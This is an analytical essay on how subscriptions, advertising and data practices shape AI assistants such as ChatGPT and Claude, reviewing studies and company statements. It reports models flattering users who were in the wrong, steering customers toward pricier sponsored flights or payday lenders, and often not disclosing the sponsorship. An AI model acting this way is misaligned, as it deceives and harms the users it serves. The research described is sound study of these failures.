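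According to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, Altman told OpenAI staff during a "code red" in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He also wanted it at the top of LM Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. "User signals" covers one-click feedback and the choices people make when ChatGPT shows them two answers side by side, which it does millions of times a day. OpenAI had relied heavily on these choices to train GPT-4o. People who worked on early versions trained this way said the models were hardly any better at science or reasoning, but the public loved them on LM Arena. One of these people described the effect on ChatGPT's daily users as "a 'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that relying too much on such signals could make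 the model unsafe.

The temptation may have a simple cause. *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT*, by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati, cites an employee who recalls that every big upgrade to the underlying model used to bring a surge in use, because people easily found ways to get useful answers from it. It reports that some staff had more recently noticed a worrying change in how users reacted to improvements. If a more intelligent model is no longer enough by itself to bring users back, a company that needs them to return will look for other ways to achieve that.

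### Paying to keep GPT-4o

What happened to GPT-4o after the update is the closest thing to a direct test of what subscribers will pay for. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Many users complained that the new model was cold. One told Altman at a public Q&A that the switch had "killed off someone" they thought of as a friend. OpenAI then brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers.

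Some people were attached to a model that OpenAI itself had criticised, and they now had to subscribe to keep it. They may have known what they wanted, since a sense of companionship is worth something and adults are free to pay for it. But they are also the people OpenAI meant when it said that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of emotional dependency. The company can't tell from a subscription payment whether a customer has found comfort or has a problem.

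OpenAI retired the model altogether on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, perhaps 100,000 people, and that some of them were distressed to lose it. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company that cared only about keeping subscribers would have had some reason to go on selling it. But OpenAI was risking little revenue. If all 100,000 had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, it would have lost $24 million a year, compared with the nearly $10 billion it had expected from ChatGPT in 2025.

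### Do people prefer the assistant that flatters them?

OpenAI's experience comes from one product, and many things changed at once, but experiments can isolate the effect of flattery. The best known are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026).

The researchers first measured how common the problem was. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had decided that the poster was. Eleven models from several companies sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average. Across all the tests, the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. The models included a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the tendency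 existed well before the April update made it notorious.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o in an eight-round live chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse.

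In the live chat, people whose assistant took their side were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for people who read about an imagined dispute, at 62% and 43% for conviction and 28% and 21% for repair. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those whose assistant had disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose assistant had flattered them.

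Participants still preferred the flattering assistant. After the live chat, they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it for similar questions 13% higher, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They often described it as objective or fair. In one of the experiments, researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it came from an AI thought less of the advice but were swayed just as much.

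For the subscription argument, these results matter because the same people were less inclined to mend a quarrel and more inclined to come back. They have limits that bear on exactly this point:

- Return was a stated intention after one session. Nobody had to pay, and nobody checked whether people came back.
- The assistant that didn't flatter was under orders to disapprove. The 13% is therefore the gap between an assistant that says you were right and one that says you were wrong, and a balanced adviser might lose much less custom. The researchers had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as approval.
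- In the live chat nobody knew who had really been at fault. Some of the people the assistant criticised may have apologised for things they didn't do. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, at least for readers who trust Reddit's verdict.

The experiments make the direction of the invented example plausible, but they don't support its 92% figure, because an increase in stated intention can't be converted into a renewal rate.

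Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that the chatting made them worse, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more. But on these figures, a company would be wrong to assume that its most frequent users are the ones it serves best.

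### What OpenAI changed, and what changed back

OpenAI apologised and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when it uses feedback, to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and to hold back a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good. The last promise is the most valuable, if OpenAI keeps it, because it would have stopped the launch of HH. Long-term satisfaction is a better goal than an immediate thumbs-up, but a person can stay satisfied for a long time with an adviser who always takes their side.

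OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break in August 2025, and here the subscription does help. Long sessions are expensive to serve, so a company charging a flat fee can encourage people to stop and may save money by doing so. The effect of the reminders depends on how many people stop.

GPT-5 also seems to have been an improvement. Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory found it much better in simulated crises, but still weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. OpenAI said that changes in October 2025 led to a 65% drop in the rate of answers that fell short of its mental health guidance. Most of this evidence concerns people in crisis, but sycophancy is a broader problem,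 since an assistant can respond well to a suicidal user and still overpraise other users' business plans.

These results show that OpenAI can make its models less flattering when it decides to, but customers didn't welcome the change. Within about two months of GPT-5's launch, staff were reading that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and two months after that Altman was asking for better use of user signals. According to the Journal, OpenAI says it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence. That may well be true, but the balance matters, and the company sets it while under pressure to grow.

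Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy and that market forces are unlikely to curb it either. This goes slightly too far, since ridicule forced OpenAI to withdraw an update in four days. Mowshowitz is more hopeful. He thinks a company with a good reputation could sell companions that encourage people to make friends and get out of the house, and that bad products needn't drive out good ones. The newsletter writer Byrne Hobart replied that people will leave such a companion for "the one who loves them just the way they are", and Mowshowitz grants that some will. The evidence so far fits a position between the two, in which customers reward flattery that feels like good judgement but punish it when it embarrasses them.

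### Who pays OpenAI and Anthropic

All this matters more to a company the more of its money comes from consumers. OpenAI has depended heavily on consumer revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that the company needed to keep increasing subscription revenue to satisfy investors, and InterCapital, an investment firm, described its revenue mix in 2026 as dominated by consumers. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies for investors, says that retention at businesses of this kind is "behavioral rather than contractual", meaning that no contract binds customers and the company depends on whether they feel like staying each month. Customers are therefore free to leave, as OpenAI's argument requires, but the company also has a reason to influence how they feel.

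Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. According to the research firm Sacra, about 11,900 customers that spent at least $100,000 each provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, in the year to 30 September 2026. Some 40 million smaller customers provided the other 26%. Large customers spent roughly $2.2 million each on average and small ones $230, so losing one average large account would cost Anthropic as much as losing about 9,600 small ones. The smaller group includes small firms as well as individuals, so consumers' share must be below 26%. Other estimates from earlier in 2026 put the business share at 80% to 85%.

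A company with these customers has less to gain from flattery. An engineering firm can run the code that Claude writes and see whether it works, and the manager who signs the contract is often not the person the assistant flatters. Sales seem to depend on how capable the models are. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by Anthropic's standards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period of problems with the quality of its models. OpenAI's argument predicts this result, since it implies that a company earns less than it would have when its product becomes less useful relative to its rivals.

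But the argument works here for customers who can measure what they are buying, and the customer the company has to satisfy is the business, not the person typing. An employer may want an assistant that gets more work out of its staff or records what they ask. Anthropic itself says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, that as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of the people its conduct affects and its public mission, which implies that these interests don't always coincide.

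Revenue from businesses can also recreate the problem with consumer subscriptions. If a firm builds a companion app on Claude and charges users monthly, it earns more the longer they stay, and it pays Anthropic from that revenue.

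## Can an assistant that carries advertising still act for the user?

Advertising gives a third party an interest in the conversation, because an advertiser pays OpenAI for the chance to sell something to a subscriber who is paying for ChatGPT's help. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Sam Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that his "code red" of December 2025 put OpenAI's advertising plans on hold. OpenAI announced those plans six weeks later.

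### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published on 16 January 2026 under Fidji Simo's name, lists five principles. One is about privacy, and another is a promise that there will always be a way to use ChatGPT without advertisements. The other three concern whose interests the assistant serves.

OpenAI uses "mission alignment" to mean that advertising supports its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. "Alignment" here describes how a line of business fits the company's purpose. The promise would be hard to break, because on OpenAI's account any advertisement that helps pay for free access supports the mission, including one for a product the user doesn't need.

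"Answer independence" is more concrete: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user and always keeps ads separate and clearly labelled. This is a promise of user alignment that an experiment could disprove.

Under "long-term value", OpenAI says "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

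Simo concludes that starting with these principles lets OpenAI "align our incentives with what people want from ChatGPT". But principles don't change what advertisers pay for. A hospital removes an incentive if it bars its doctors from accepting gifts from drug companies, but not if it lets them keep the gifts and tells them to ignore where they came from. OpenAI's arrangement is somewhere in between, since it takes advertisers' money but says it keeps their advertisements away from the answers.

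Simo makes a better argument in the same post when she writes that OpenAI's long-term focus is on products that people and businesses will pay for. If advertising made ChatGPT less trustworthy, OpenAI could lose subscriptions worth far more than the advertisements. That gives it a financial reason to protect the answers, but only if users can tell when the answers have got worse.

OpenAI first showed advertisements below ChatGPT's answers on 9 February 2026, to adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. Free users could turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI said it would not show advertisements near sensitive subjects such as health and politics, or to anyone it believed to be under 18.

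### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company promises that Claude won't carry sponsored links, let advertisers influence its answers, or mention products for pay.

Anthropic gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore possible causes such as stress, habits and the bedroom, while one with advertising would also have to consider whether this was a chance to sell something. OpenAI's rules deal with this example fairly well. They bar advertisers from influencing the answer, and a conversation about insomnia should count as a health topic and carry no ads.

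The more serious objection is to advertisements that are separate from the answers, as OpenAI's are. Anthropic argues that these still reward a company for engagement, meaning the time people spend and how often they return, when the most useful conversation might be short.

Whether this is true of time spent depends on what an answer costs. A longer conversation earns money only if

share of answers with an advertisement × income per advertisement > cost of an answer

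If an answer costs two cents, as in the earlier examples, and one answer in four carries an advertisement, each advertisement must bring in more than eight cents before the company gains from an extra question. Below that, long conversations lose money, as they do under a flat fee. If the cost of an answer falls to 0.2 cents, an advertisement needs to bring in only 0.8 cents, so Anthropic's objection gets stronger as AI gets cheaper.

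OpenAI's promise covers time spent but doesn't mention return visits, which the company tracks and has tried to increase. Each return visit is another chance to show an advertisement, and OpenAI could tune ChatGPT to bring people back without breaking its promise.

Anthropic is wrong to suggest that advertising would introduce an incentive to keep users coming back, since a company that sells subscriptions already has one. Advertising mainly changes the value of users who don't pay. They would otherwise cost the company money until they upgraded, but ads can make them profitable even if they never upgrade, provided they keep returning.

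Advertising also makes some conversations worth more than others. OpenAI's rules allow ads beside a discussion of new kitchens but not beside one about depression. The company would therefore gain if ChatGPT steered conversations towards shopping a little more often, even if advertisers had no influence on its answers. Training ChatGPT to do this would break OpenAI's promise to optimise for helpfulness, but it would be hard to detect.

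Anthropic accepts that some kinds of advertising are better than others, and that users who explicitly choose to see sponsored content might avoid some of these problems. Its main worry is that advertising incentives grow once a company's revenue targets depend on them.

### Is a helpful answer "Claude's only incentive"?

Anthropic makes a stronger claim when it discusses shopping. It writes that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer," whether someone asks about running shoes, mortgage rates or restaurants.

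Claude has no income, so any financial incentive belongs to Anthropic. When Claude recommends running shoes, no shoe company pays for a mention, and Anthropic earns the same whichever pair Claude recommends. But Anthropic has a financial interest when someone asks Claude about Anthropic's own product, such as whether to upgrade or whether a rival's assistant is better at spreadsheets, because the advice affects its subscription income.

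Even the conversation about shoes isn't entirely free of commercial incentives, since people enjoy being told they have good taste, and users who enjoy a conversation are more likely to renew their subscriptions. It would be more accurate to say only that Anthropic has no financial reason to prefer one shoe to another, which is still a real advantage over an assistant that earns a commission.

Anthropic's plans for commerce could weaken Claude's ability to act for the user. The company wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings from start to finish, and says that the user, not an advertiser, should initiate them. It doesn't say whether it would take a share of each sale. If it did, it could earn more from one shop than from another, even when the user initiated the purchase.

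Anthropic promises that if it needs to revisit its approach, it will be "transparent about our reasons for doing so". "Claude will remain ad-free" therefore describes a policy that the company can change as long as it explains why. Anthropic is less tempted than OpenAI to run ads because it depends much less on consumers, which makes the pledge more believable but also less of a sacrifice.

### The two commitments in late 2026

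In mid-October 2026, Anthropic's page still carried the pledge, and OpenAI still promised answer independence. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), last updated in August, ends with a list of what "will always remain true": independent and unbiased answers, private conversations, and meaningful control for users. The promise about time spent is missing from this list and from the post's paragraphs on "long-term value", which are now about making advertisements relevant. OpenAI hasn't withdrawn that promise, and the post refers back to the January principles, but the promise is now less prominent.

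ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. At the end of August, advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year. OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so this is about 83 cents a year per user, though many of them see no ads. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year. For now, OpenAI would be foolish to risk its subscriptions for this money, but the comparison will change if advertising keeps growing at this pace.

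The format has also changed. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, the blogger John Battelle (2026) writes that the advertisements looked "harmless enough" when he first saw them, and much like Google's 25 years earlier. But he also noticed that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats, objectives and ways of buying, which he considered a very large loophole. In February, OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the company was running auctions by October. Auctions normally give weight to what advertisers bid. That month OpenAI also introduced picture advertisements, and its examples showed them appearing while ChatGPT generates an image.

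None of this breaks the promise of answer independence, which covers the answers but not which advertisement appears beside them. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), which introduced the picture format, has a section headed "Building confidence in alignment with our Ads Principles", where "alignment" means that OpenAI keeps to its own rules.

OpenAI has also explained how it keeps advertisements separate from answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply and another chooses the advertisement. The second system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching advertisements, while a language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and suggests candidates. If the advertising system is slow or fails, the reply still appears. On this account, information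 flows from the conversation to the advertising system but not back, which is what answer independence requires. This separation would not prevent OpenAI from training the reply model to produce more conversations that advertisers like.

### Telling a model who the sponsor is

Several research teams have tested what happens without this separation. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models that they worked for a flight-booking site that earned a commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour these airlines but didn't require it. A customer then asked each model to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight was nearly twice as expensive. The researchers picked the sponsors at random, so a model's bias towards a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

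Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to customers who seemed well off 64% of the time and to those who seemed poor 49% of the time.

In a second test, the customer had already chosen an airline and wanted to book. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but the models misled people by omission. On average, they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the cases where they raised the alternative. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models that best protected customers on price, almost never disclosed it.

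The most worrying test involved a customer in serious financial trouble. The model had instructions to promote several named payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1% of trials, while each of the other nine models in this test did so in at least 60%.

A model that recommends the expensive flight is doing roughly what the booking site suggested, so this is a failure of user alignment but not obviously of technical alignment. Recommending the loans is a technical failure too, because the site had asked for promotion only where it helped the customer. Wu and colleagues found another such failure when they told models to serve the customer's interests alone. Most models became less likely to recommend the sponsor, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to, often recommending it in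 over 90% of trials. An honest booking site that used these two models could have given them the right instruction and still let its customers down.

Did the models care about the site's profits? Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the customer's wealth, and fitted a formula to the models' choices:

chance of recommending the sponsor = σ(α − β × extra price / customer's wealth + γ × commission)

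The function σ converts any number into a probability. α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is how much that tendency falls when the extra cost would hurt the customer, and γ is how much it changes with the money the site would earn. Most models' recommendations varied with the customer's wealth, but the effect of the commission was much less consistent.

A later replication, *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), found that with a 1% commission, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of customers who had $500 and 93% of those who had $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the recommendation rate by at most seven percentage points. The model seems to have followed a hint from whoever wrote its instructions, unless the customer plainly couldn't afford the flight, rather than pursued profit for the site.

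### Can users protect themselves?

Maier and colleagues ran the tests on 12 models, ten of them open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. The researchers then added a short request to the customer's message and tried four versions of it:

| What the customer added | Sponsored flight recommended by open models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
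| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

With the last version of the request, OpenAI's two models never recommended the sponsored flight in 200 trials. The paper's title credits the table, but the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked almost as well without a table. So the experiment shows that models obey customers who know exactly what they want. This helps with flights, where the cheapest acceptable option is usually the right one, but much less with choosing a lawyer or a mattress. People are most likely to ask for a recommendation when they don't have their own rule for choosing.

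The exact percentages need some caution because Maier and colleagues used other models to classify the replies. The rate for the open models was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which model did the classifying, while the result for the table request stayed between 1.0% and 1.9%. They also found that small technical choices could badly distort the results. In one early version, the classifying model ran out of space before classifying the reply, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%.

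The researchers found that the two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, promoted payday lenders in 200 out of 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 out of 1,000. But they counted a promotion whenever a reply contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned the customer against payday loans would also have counted. They read 30 replies and estimated that this error was below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to show that, since even with no mistakes among them, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 10%. The finding probably holds, because Wu and colleagues also found high rates for most models, but the method can't support a figure as exact as 200 out of 200. Both OpenAI models were also old by 2026.

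### When the advertisement is only nearby

In these tests someone had asked the models to favour a sponsor, but a study of drug advertising shows that models can do so without being asked. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, with Mahmud Omar as first author, published the study, *Ad-verse Effects*, in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026. Shryock (2026) describes it in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*.

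In one study, researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians and asked them to choose a treatment. Sometimes they put a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement immediately before the case. Everything else stayed the same, so any consistent difference must come from the advertisement. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the share rose from 0% to 100%.

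*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), an article on the French-language medical site iamedicale.org, reports that the advertisement described the product without asking the model to recommend it. The article gives an effect of more than 20 percentage points for Google's three models, between 3 and 18 for OpenAI's, and no clear effect for the three most advanced Claude models in the study. So a model's susceptibility isn't inevitable, and developers may be able to reduce it.

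Mount Sinai's *Drug Ads Can Influence AI Treatment Recommendations, Study Finds* (2026) stresses that the shift in recommendations happened even when several treatments were clinically appropriate. The advertisements didn't clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. This limits the harm but also makes the influence hard to notice, because a doctor who checked the answer would find nothing wrong. The models mentioned the advertisement in only about 30% of the written answers the researchers examined.

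This study is the best argument for OpenAI's decision to keep advertisements away from the model that writes the answers, but it also suggests where that separation could fail. In January, OpenAI said that users might soon be able to ask questions about an advertisement directly. To answer them, an assistant would presumably have to read the advertisement or other material from the advertiser, which would bring the conditions much closer to those of the drug study. Yet a user who asks whether the advertised cottage is better than a hotel needs independent advice.

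### How well does it work on people?

A biased recommendation does no harm if people ignore it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models.

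| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

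Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.

The second row is the closest match to what OpenAI does, but only a loose one, because the sponsored books were unlabeled and appeared among the chatbot's own suggestions. Even so, the difference from the search page was too small to distinguish from chance. The conversation was what swayed people. If that carries over to other products, an assistant that argues for the sponsor is much more powerful than an advertisement placed below an answer, which works like a fairly ordinary advertisement.

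The labels had little effect. People who knew that the chatbot would promote certain books chose them nearly as often as people who didn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI promises that advertisements are clearly labelled and that they don't influence answers. This evidence suggests that the second promise is far more important, because labels would do little to protect users if advertisements did influence answers.

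Sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books were as good as the others on average, and the experiment doesn't show that the persuaded readers ended up with worse books. When the researchers offered participants a dollar in place of their book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Real sponsorship isn't random, however, and the company that can pay the most for a recommendation may be the one with the highest profit on each sale.

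### Influence through the question

An assistant can also favour a sponsor before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) used one model to question a simulated customer and another to make the recommendation, and only the questioning model was told who the sponsor was.

In one of Li's examples, a customer is choosing between two pairs of headphones with equal battery life. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, and the other is much better on a third feature. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A customer who cares most about the third feature truthfully answers "comfort", and the recommender, which is unbiased, suggests the sponsored pair. On Li's scale, that pair is worth 0.525 to the customer, and the other would have been worth 0.760.

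Across 40 cases, instructing the questioning model to ask this kind of lopsided question raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%. Telling it only that the platform would benefit from a sale changed no choices. The test was small and its customers were simulated, so it can't show how often real shopping assistants do this. But it identifies a gap in the idea of answer independence, because a company could keep every advertiser away from the model that writes the final recommendation and still influence the outcome through the earlier questions.

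### What this means for ChatGPT

None of these experiments tested ChatGPT's advertising system. The researchers put the sponsor's name or the advertisement into the material that the model read, which OpenAI says it doesn't do. The results show that models are easy to steer in this way and that people often follow them without noticing, but the results give no reason to think that the advertisements now running in ChatGPT change its answers. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees advertisements in the live product, not whether they affect its answers.

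The experiments are more directly relevant to shops and travel companies that run their own assistants. Wu and colleagues mention Amazon, Expedia and Booking.com as examples. Such a company can instruct its assistant to favor certain products, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows businesses to do this with OpenAI's models, as in the example of the shop called Acme. Answer independence is a promise about ChatGPT, so it doesn't protect a customer who uses the same model on a booking site.

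### Who gains when advertising pays for access

OpenAI's main defence of advertising is that it gives more people access to better AI. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) examines this claim with an economic model in which a single company sets the quality, price and amount of advertising for each of several plans. In the model, advertising brings in money but makes the service less useful, either because it distorts the advice or because users trust the advice less.

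Without advertising, such a company may refuse to serve people who would happily pay a little, because a decent cheap plan would tempt its best customers to switch down. In the model, θ is how much a customer values quality, and the company serves a customer only if

θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ) > 0

where F(θ) is the share of customers who value quality less than this one does, and f(θ) is how densely customers cluster at that level. The second term represents the income the company would lose from everyone who values quality more. If customers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula becomes 2θ − 1, and the company offers nothing useful to the bottom half. Advertising income can make some of these people worth serving. This supports OpenAI's claim about access.

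The effect on other customers is less welcome, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there are no running costs, and ten people value a premium plan at $20 a month and a basic plan at $10. Twenty others value the basic plan at $4 and won't pay for premium.

1. Without advertising, the company sells the basic plan for $4. A premium customer who switched down would get something worth $10 for $4, a gain of $6. To keep these customers, the company can charge at most $14 for premium. Its income is 10 × $14 + 20 × $4 = $220.
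2. The company now puts advertisements in the basic plan and earns $3 a month from them for each user. They make the plan less useful, so it is worth only $7 to the first group and $3 to the second, and the company cuts its price to $3. Switching down now gains a premium customer only $4, so the company can charge $16 for premium. Its income is 10 × $16 + 20 × ($3 + $3) = $280.

The premium plan carries no advertisements and is no better than before, but it costs $2 more because the alternative has got worse. Ji and colleagues find the same thing in their general model. When plans with some advertising exist alongside plans with none, some people on the fully advertising-funded plans gain, while people on the other plans lose. OpenAI's $8 Go plan also shows advertisements, so it seems to fall between the fully advertising-funded plans and those with no advertising.

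The model assumes a monopoly, but a dissatisfied ChatGPT subscriber can switch to Claude, which should hold prices down. It also assumes that advertising makes the service worse. If OpenAI keeps its promise about answers, that could happen only if users trust the service less or hold back information. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its measures of consumer trust had not changed, but it gave no figures. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation.

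If the model is roughly right, a moderate limit on advertising could leave consumers better off overall than a ban or no limit, because a ban would remove the money that pays for the free service. The model also makes OpenAI's promise to "align our incentives with what people want from ChatGPT" hard to interpret, since a free user who could never afford a subscription may want the advertisements to continue, while a Plus subscriber who never sees one may be paying more because of them.

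## What do companies do with users' conversations?

The largest American AI developers may use people's conversations with assistants to train later models unless the user opts out, even if the user pays for a subscription without advertisements. People discuss their debts, health problems and marriages in these conversations. OpenAI trains on conversations by default for customers on its $20 plan as well as for those who pay nothing.

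In a post promising to keep advertisements out of Claude, Anthropic wrote that it wants Claude to "act unambiguously in our users' interests". This promise of user alignment covers how Claude behaves during a conversation, but Anthropic decides what happens to the conversation afterwards. Claude could give excellent advice about a divorce, and Anthropic could then use the chat in a way the user would have refused if asked.

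### The Stanford comparison

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford researchers started with each company's main policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened a new account with each chatbot to collect the policies they came across in the sign-up screens and settings. This gave them 28 documents, whose contents they sorted by hand into categories based mainly on California's privacy law. A second team member reviewed each person's work. They didn't use language models for the sorting because they didn't consider them reliable enough.

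King and colleagues concluded that all six companies they studied train on consumers' chats by default, and that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep some or all of them indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Business customers' data is generally left out of training unless they opt in. The researchers call this difference between consumers and businesses a two-tiered system.

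The study shows what companies write about their practices, which is often vague. Google and Meta said only that they could use chats for training, and King and colleagues counted such wording as a yes unless the company ruled out training on chats. Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention AI training at all. The researchers relied instead on a fairly explicit notice inside its chatbot, but their table still marks Amazon as "Not Specified". The claim about all six companies is probably right, but the evidence is better for some than for others.

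The researchers had to read six documents to establish what OpenAI did with chats, and they doubted that an ordinary customer could do the same.

### What four companies' terms allow

The details for OpenAI and Anthropic come from their own terms and help pages. The details for Google and Meta come from King and colleagues, except for Meta's later change to its advertising.

| Company | Date of policy | Trains on consumer chats by default? | How to refuse | How long it keeps chats | Do chats shape advertising? |
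|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 September 2026 (US) | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes, on the Free and Go plans |
| Anthropic | 8 July 2026; training terms from September 2025 | Yes | Turn off the training setting | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise 30 days | No advertisements in Claude |
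| Google | May 2025 | Yes | Unclear | 18 months by default; three years for chats that human reviewers have read | Not part of the Stanford comparison |
| Meta | May 2025; advertising from December 2025 | Yes | No clear way | As long as Meta considers necessary | Yes, in most countries |

Google's entry is unclear because King and colleagues write that the company offers no clear way to opt out, but list one in their table. Google and Meta may also have changed their policies since the study, as several companies revised theirs while it was under way.

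OpenAI's switch for turning off training doesn't cover everything. According to the company's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, voice conversations and the working environments of its coding tool, Codex, each have a separate control. In Trusted Access, a programme for more sensitive work such as cybersecurity, OpenAI may train on session content even if the user has turned training off. The exception most likely to affect ordinary users is feedback. If someone who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs-down, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training.

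According to its help page about retention, Anthropic takes 30 days to remove a conversation from its storage systems after the user deletes it. The five-year period applies to copies in its training systems, and Anthropic removes identifying details from those copies.

### Anthropic changes its default

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly opted in. On 28 August, it announced new terms in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025), which begins by saying that the company is "now giving users the choice" to let it use their data. Users already had that choice, but the new terms changed the default from opt-in to opt-out. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records the change for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms.

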